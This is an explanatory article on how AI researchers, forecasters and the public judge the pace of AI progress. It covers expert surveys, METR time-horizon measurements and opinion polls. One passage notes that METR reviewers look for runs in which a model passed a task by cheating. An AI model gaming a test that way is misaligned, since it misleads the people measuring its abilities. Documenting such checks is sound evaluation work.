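# How Researchers, Regulators and the Public Perceive the Pace of AI Progress, and Why the Differences Matter

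## How beliefs about the pace of AI are measured

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the speed at which AI systems gain abilities, come into use and alter society. Survey researchers, pollsters and forecasting organisations collect beliefs about this pace from AI researchers, regulators, professional forecasters and the general public. The answers inform decisions. For example, a ministry that expects machines to match its skilled staff within five years will plan its training budget differently from one that expects the same in fifty. The answers also depend heavily on method, and a change in who answers, what the question covers or the form in which people give a date can move a result by decades.

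### Capability, adoption and effects

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. Adoption is how many people and firms use it, and for how much of their work. Effects are the changes that follow in jobs, science, politics or daily life. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions. Language models drafted this RAND review, and the four researchers directed and checked it. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches or beats people at most mental work) to people answering about different stages. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, as the review reports, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Full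 automation also requires employers to put the machines to work, but a newspaper could quote either year as the date researchers expect.

Measurements of AI itself also differ on how fast it is improving. On benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the length of task that AI can finish has been growing several-fold a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares that growth with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own staff's work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied a task length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Both companies already use the models, so slow adoption does not explain much of the gap.

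The ratios are rough. Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into task lengths, and critics have replied that the index may be poorly suited to this, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the two companies' models, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold leaves room for a lot of error, and two well-informed people could look at the different figures and honestly disagree about how fast AI is moving.

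### Estimates and judgements

Asking when AI will be able to do a task calls for an estimate, while asking whether AI is developing too fast calls for a judgement, in which people compare the speed they perceive with the speed they would like. A person's answer to one question does not determine their answer to the other. A schoolteacher who expects chatbots to stay mediocre for decades may still tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, because schools are adopting chatbots before anyone has checked how they affect pupils. An engineer who expects machines to outdo scientists by 2030, and looks forward to it, may call the same pace too slow.

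Low expectations of AI and disapproval of it can occur together. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the US public. In the April and May 2026 round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did, and expected one software milestone seven years later. Yet only 42.0% of the public foresaw a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 57.5% of the experts. These figures compare groups, and a pessimistic forecast is slightly different from a complaint about speed, but they show that a worried public does not necessarily expect rapid change.

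### Asking for a date

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Survey designers use two types of question to measure timelines. In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the probability that AI will reach that level by a given year, such as 2030. In a fixed-probability question, they estimate the year by which AI will have a given probability, such as 50%, of reaching it.

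METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used the fixed-year form in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among the proven forecasters.

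The wording of a question about AI timelines can by itself shift the dates people give by ten to fifteen years. A fixed-year question asks how likely an event is to have happened by a given year, while a fixed-probability question asks by what year the event will have reached a given probability. The two forms would be interchangeable if people had a settled probability in mind for every year, but they do not. One likely reason the answers differ is that the number in the question works as a hint. Someone asked about 2030 may answer 5% or 10% to allow for surprises, without ever having thought of 2030 as a serious candidate. Another is that someone who thinks the event will never happen can answer 0% to a fixed-year question but has no year to give in answer to a fixed-probability question.

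Combining individual answers cannot create the difference if the researchers report medians. If everyone answered consistently, the group's median probability would reach 50% in the year that was its median answer to the fixed-probability question, because both happen once half the group thinks the event at least as likely as not. With means, the two years can differ even if everyone answers consistently.

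LEAP's AGI question combines the two forms and is easy to misread. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then gave a year for this, assuming it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert probability of 80%. On the assumption that it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

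If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's, the overall probability of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability by 2050 is 40%, not 50%, because 2050 is the halfway point of an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the year by which AGI is as likely as not falls somewhere in the late 2050s.

### Medians, spreads and samples

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Forecasting researchers like it because a few extreme answers hardly move it. Suppose five people give the chance of a disaster as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 12%, but neither shows how much these people disagree. In the pilot survey, which had only 8 experts and 10 proven forecasters, METR found that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and warned that some of the group figures were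 fragile as a result.

That spread between people is separate from each person's uncertainty about their own forecast. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Members of a group can give similar medians while each is very unsure, and the reverse also happens.

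How well a survey's answers represent a wider population depends on how the organisers recruited the respondents. For a probability sample, a pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, and so knows each person's chance of selection. The pollster can then calculate the margin of error, which for 1,000 answers is about three percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, often from an online panel that pays them a little. Pollsters weight the volunteers' answers to match the census on age, sex and education, but weighting cannot remove differences that the census does not record, such as ease with computers, which surely affects opinions of AI.

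Expert surveys face a more basic problem because nobody has a list of all the experts. Organisers may contact everyone who meets some rule, such as having published at a large machine learning conference, and survey those who reply, or they may invite a panel. For its pilot, METR invited people with technical research experience in AI or experience in forecasting it. One of the eight participants held a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the group does not represent AI experts in general.

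A researcher, in the strict sense, does technical work on AI at a university, company or institute. "Expert" is broader, and LEAP's experts include economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. "Regulators" here includes both the officials who draft and enforce rules and the legislators, ministers and their advisers who decide what those rules will be. The public means the adult residents of a country, and a result from one country may not hold in another.

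### Forecasters and their scores

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. METR counted people as superforecasters if they had placed in the top 2% in one year of a four-year forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s, or if they had been highly accurate on the public site Good Judgment Open. Most of the tournament questions concerned geopolitics, so a good record there is stronger evidence of care with probabilities than of insight into machine learning.

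Calibration is the match between the probabilities that people state and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% come true. The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so a person who believes the probability is 80% and reports it can expect a score of 0.16. Any other answer would raise the expected score. Claiming certainty that the event will happen, for example, would raise it to 0.20.

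A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without identifying which events are more likely to happen. If 30% of events in a field happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21.

AI forecasts are difficult to score because few have come due. Sarma and colleagues list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast of AGI by 2050 cannot be scored until AGI arrives or 2050 passes, so for now scoring relies largely on short-range questions, many of them about benchmarks.

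### METR's time horizon

LEAP's questions and Cotra's forecast both draw on the 50% time horizon, a benchmark that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI ability in human terms. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by cheating. Last, the staff fit an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance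 of success from the length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

The fit gives $a$ and $b$ for each model. The 50% horizon is $t_{50}=e^{a/b}$, where the curve crosses one half. The 80% horizon is $t_{50}\times 4^{-1/b}$, which is always shorter; with $b=1$ it is a quarter as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. In January, METR (2026) explained that this would require around 300 very diverse tasks in every band of length, almost none of them faulty.

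The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it for the time that an AI can work on its own. AI agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything that takes a person two hours. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the result. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and an employee who knew the project would need less time.

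Long horizons are hard to estimate precisely, because the suite has few long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, when it estimated the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

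METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human completion times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

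Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks for METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying reporting by The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. By Cotra's account, it doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, which is somewhat under fourfold annual growth.

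The update also covers open-ended work that can't be scored automatically, on which the models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that when METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

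## Surveys of AI researchers

Commentators often quote two dates, 2047 and 2116, as the AI research community's forecast for machines that can replace people. Both come from the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led that wave and others in 2016, 2022 and 2024. A journal published the full analysis of the 2022 and 2023 waves only in October 2025, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), that team reworded many of the questions, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other waves.

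### Who answered, and what they forecast

In 2022 Grace's team wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) took part. For 2023 the team widened the pool to six conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the roughly 18,500 with working email addresses. The team offered everyone $50 because a small trial had shown that this substantially raised the response rate.

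Respondents answered one of two questions about when human-level AI would arrive. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

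Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives $F_i(t)$, the probability that person $i$ assigns to the milestone by year $t$, and then averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The 50% date, 2047, is the year in which this average reaches one half, not the median researcher's answer. Respondents who think the milestone will never happen lower the average in every year.

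| Aggregate forecast | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not explain the jump, because those from the two original conferences and those newly included gave dates only about three months apart.

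Oddly, the nearer forecasts moved very little. Respondents also gave dates for 39 narrower tasks, and the dates for the 32 that had been in the 2022 wave came forward by only one year on average. Eleven of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than seven years before. Researchers apparently came to expect the distant goal much sooner without expecting the steps towards it much sooner.

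### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In all three waves, the occupation question produced a date more than sixty years later than the task question did. Read literally, the occupation question should produce the same date or an earlier one, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do everything any occupation involves, including surgery and teaching.

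The instructions excluded the delay between inventing the machines and putting them to work, so that delay should not explain the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, though some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway. The preprint of the article (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists this possibility among several. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect wars or collapse had a reason to give a later date for occupations. Some may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Before the occupation question, respondents also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date.

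The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because the two questions differ in all these ways at once. Sampling does not explain the gap, since the team assigned the questions at random, and the gap appears whether people name years or give probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance, the median was 20 years away for every task and 70 years away for every occupation. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. The form of the question also made a large difference. On the task question, the group given fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, and the group given fixed probabilities reached it after 17.

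Other answers from 2023 are also hard to reconcile. The aggregate date by which machines would do every task better than people was 2047, but the date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 2050. The dates for automating the work of surgeons and AI researchers also fell after 2047. Researchers probably work out an answer when asked, rather than consulting a settled picture of the future, and the details of the question affect their answer.

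Adamczewski also showed that the forecast depends heavily on how the answers are combined. Pooling the two questions and taking the median of the individual curves, instead of the mean as the original team did, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Under the original method, the occupation forecast does not reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable group thinks that full automation is very unlikely even in the distant future. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but is more confident that any summary should show how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

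A single year is a poor summary of what AI researchers believe, yet Adamczewski found that reports quote the task date far more often than the occupation date. The change from 2060 to 2047 is better evidence than either year alone, because the question's wording stayed the same.

### The milestones compared with AI in 2026

In 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of managing each of 33 of the 39 narrower tasks within ten years. They expected it to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Models now finish some software tasks that take a person a working week, so building the website, at least, already looks easy for them, two years before the forecast date.

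The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists the six tasks that respondents expected AI to take longest to achieve. These included wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years), proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22 years) and solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years).

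A task that surveyed AI researchers expected to take 27 years took about three. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it.

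The evidence on the machine learning paper is less clear. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that humans had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Respondents had expected the paper to come eight years before the open problem in mathematics, so they seem to have misjudged the order of events as well as the speed. One early success does not refute a probabilistic forecast, and a full scoring would need many more events.

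According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the survey's median respondent also gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2033.

### Perceived and preferred speed

Grace's team also asked researchers directly about the speed of progress. In 2023, 60% said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. The median respondent had spent five years in their area, so many were comparing roughly 2018 to 2020 with 2021 to 2023. Majorities also reported acceleration in 2016 (67%) and 2022 (56%).

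Respondents who saw AI accelerating evidently disagreed about whether it was going too fast. The team asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current rate and 38% a faster one.

They were also unsure what would follow human-level AI. The median respondent saw about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. In this argument, AI systems that do nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent put the chance of such a speed-up within two years of human-level AI at only 20%. Both figures were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is surprising given how far the forecast dates for human-level AI had moved.

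### Whether scaling will lead to AGI

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published a survey of 475 researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that AGI would come from scaling up current AI approaches, meaning building larger versions of existing kinds of model with more data and computing power. It also reports that 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Nearly 80% of the survey's respondents said that current perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality.

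The 76% figure comes from a question about a method, with no date attached, though newspapers can easily mistake it for a timeline. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more good idea could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2030. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as a current approach, and the leading models have changed a great deal since they answered. The result on perceptions is similarly ambiguous. Most respondents probably had hype in mind, but someone who thinks the public underrates AI could have given the same answer.

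In their own survey, run from University College London (UCL), O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team did not define AGI. If both surveys are roughly right, many researchers believe that AGI will come but that today's methods alone will not produce it.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL took a different approach from Grace's team, asking researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They argue that asking for probabilities of catastrophe treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a large preprint site between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. One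 researcher drafted the categories, and the team then sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

No single worry dominated among the researchers surveyed, with the most common, malicious use, named by 10.6%. Misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) followed. Existential risk, meaning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction, was the main worry of 3.4%. The speed of AI development worried 1.6% most, and 1.0% were most worried that progress might slow down or stall.

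O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and that public debate gives existential risk too much prominence. The 3% figure for existential risk is a solid finding about what comes first to researchers' minds, but the category is narrow. Another 4.0% named alignment and control (whether AI will act on human values and stay under human direction), and 1.0% named human disempowerment. Some answers may carry more than one of these labels, so the three categories together account for at most 8.4%, which is still less than malicious use.

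The figure is also compatible with Grace's results, which look far more alarming. In the 2023 Expert Survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Someone can give those odds and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. The open-ended question shows each person's top worry, but not how likely they think the others are.

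The UCL team compared researchers with the public by reusing some questions from the Office for National Statistics' 2023 survey of British adults. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, against 57% of the public, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, against 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, against 36% of the public. But when people picked harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

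This comparison is between researchers from 92 countries and the public of one, surveyed a year apart. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference on any major issue between the UK researchers in their sample and the others, which makes the mismatch in countries less of a problem. The Pew Research Center asked American experts and adults the same questions, which allows a cleaner comparison. Despite the agreement about harms, 55% of researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

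### Company and university researchers

Surveys show only modest differences between company and university researchers, although outsiders often suspect that people who work for AI companies exaggerate the speed of progress or play down its dangers. Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or similar disempowerment. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median of about 13% to an extremely good outcome, against 10% for university researchers. Most of the background factors the team tested did not significantly predict researchers' forecast dates or their views on outcomes. The clearest exception for dates was that people who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

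In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment. Both surveys group all industry researchers together, whether they work at a bank or at OpenAI, so the results reveal little about the few companies that build the leading models.

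### Self-selection and forecasting skill

With a response rate of 15%, self-selection could easily skew the results. If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to respond, the average date will be too early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows how far a self-selected sample can differ. Its respondents had volunteered to forecast AI, and most had some experience in the field. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, 17 years before the Expert Survey's date. The exercise took place later, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

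Grace's team tried to limit selection bias by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because they disapproved of its content. The team also compared public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Company researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women and highly cited authors were also under-represented. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. Since people educated there expect human-level AI sooner, a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date for it.

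In response to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures, AI Impacts also checked the answers of respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is a convincing reply about the median, but it does not rule out every kind of bias, and Grace concedes that no survey of this sort can.

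Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who opened the survey, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the people they invited. They did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that some self-selection is likely. The Expert Survey has stronger sampling, but the UCL survey's open question has the advantage of not prompting respondents to mention extinction.

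The objection that AI researchers are not forecasters is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely accept it. They write that the predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, and point to the effects of wording and the wide disagreement as signs of inaccuracy. Their two main defences are that averages of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are not, and that policymakers have to act on some view of the future, so the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than one official's unstated guess.

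The second defence seems right to me as far as it goes, but the first works only if people's errors cancel out.

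## Polls of the public

Pollsters can check their samples against census figures, so they avoid the worst problem of expert surveys. Katja Grace's team asked researchers for dates, but pollsters usually ask people whether AI is moving too fast or how it makes them feel. The few who have asked for dates got answers ranging from two years to never.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was "about right", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think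 AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story on the poll.

In February, the Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 adults a similar question. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so nearly everyone in that poll must have picked one. The share saying "too fast" is almost the same in both polls, but the other two answers have larger shares in AP-NORC's. Unsure people who have to choose apparently pick one of the milder answers, which suggests that most of those who say "too fast" do hold that opinion.

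Other wordings and dates give different figures. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research group interested in whether AI could be sentient, found that 49% of Americans thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 19% were unsure and 2.5% thought it too slow. Compared with Pew's 2026 figures, these results suggest that the increase in "too fast" answers came mostly from people who had been content with the pace. The two organisations recruited their samples differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The Sentience Institute also cites a poll from around the same time by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The 72% is far above the Sentience Institute's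 49%, probably because the question left little room for people who were happy with the current pace.

Very few members of the public think AI is moving too slowly, whereas in Grace's 2023 survey, about as many researchers preferred faster progress as slower.

In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". Part of this gap may reflect which party holds the presidency. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. People who don't trust the regulator have a good reason to think the industry is moving too fast, whatever they believe about the technology.

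A few pollsters have asked whether AI is developing faster than people expected, which is closer to an estimate of speed. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought so. In 2023, the polling company Public First found that 38% of respondents in the United Kingdom thought recent progress had been faster than they expected, and 8% thought it had been slower. These answers suggest that many people had underestimated AI, but each person was comparing AI with their own expectations, which nobody had recorded.

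### Concern and excitement since 2021

Pew has the longest comparable series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question is therefore about adoption, not capability. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives these results for American adults:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
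|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded its 2021 question slightly differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline results). The difference probably matters little, since the answers barely changed when Pew dropped the description a year later.

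Concern rose by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT had just launched, and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. The latest wave has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so differences within that range are too small to distinguish from sampling error. AI improved greatly over those three years, so the series is a poor guide to how fast the public thinks it is moving.

The flat total also hides opposite trends in two age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned is now 11%, down from a quarter in 2021. In Pew's February survey, under-30s were the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, although younger adults use chatbots more than older adults do.

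Expectations about jobs have changed more recently. In 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults. The Pew and Gallup results agree about young adults but show different trends for the public as a whole.

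### Views outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, includes results from a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries that the polling company Ipsos ran in March and April 2025. In the survey, 59% said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before, and 52% said that the products make them nervous. Both shares can rise together because Ipsos asks about the two separately, whereas Pew's respondents have to weigh one against the other.

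Ipsos also found that 67% of respondents expected AI products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, up from 60% in 2022. The figure was over 80% in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, where people also generally welcome the change. People in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous.

In Great Britain, doubt about AI's benefits has grown mainly among people who were previously neutral. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks adults whether AI will benefit them. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who disagreed nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. The share who agreed barely changed.

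British respondents also accept some very fast forecasts when a pollster offers them. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, 56% of the public agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25% agreed with the World Economic Forum's forecast that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaces by 2030. Agreeing that something could happen is a weaker commitment than naming a date for it. The difference between the two answers also suggests that people accept forecasts that fit their worries more readily than fast forecasts in general.

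### When the public expects human-level AI

The most surprising dates come from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. From May to July 2023, the institute surveyed 1,099 American adults from online panels, balancing the sample to match the census. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute noted that these dates were earlier than recent expert surveys implied, and that forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected AGI in 2032.

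Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that they left the three terms undefined to capture what the words meant to ordinary people. Respondents seem to have understood them differently from researchers, who usually treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing. Respondents expected AGI three years earlier than human-level AI. They may have taken "general" to mean a program that can do many different things, as ChatGPT already could in 2023.

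Public First asked Americans when an AI, either a computer program or a robot, would first be "as smart as a human". *What does the public think about AI* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55% expected this by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier. The 55% includes the 28% who thought it had already happened. In Public First's UK poll, 47% expected human-level AI by then, down slightly from 49%. On these figures, the typical American expected human-level AI somewhat earlier than 2047, the date from Grace's survey of researchers.

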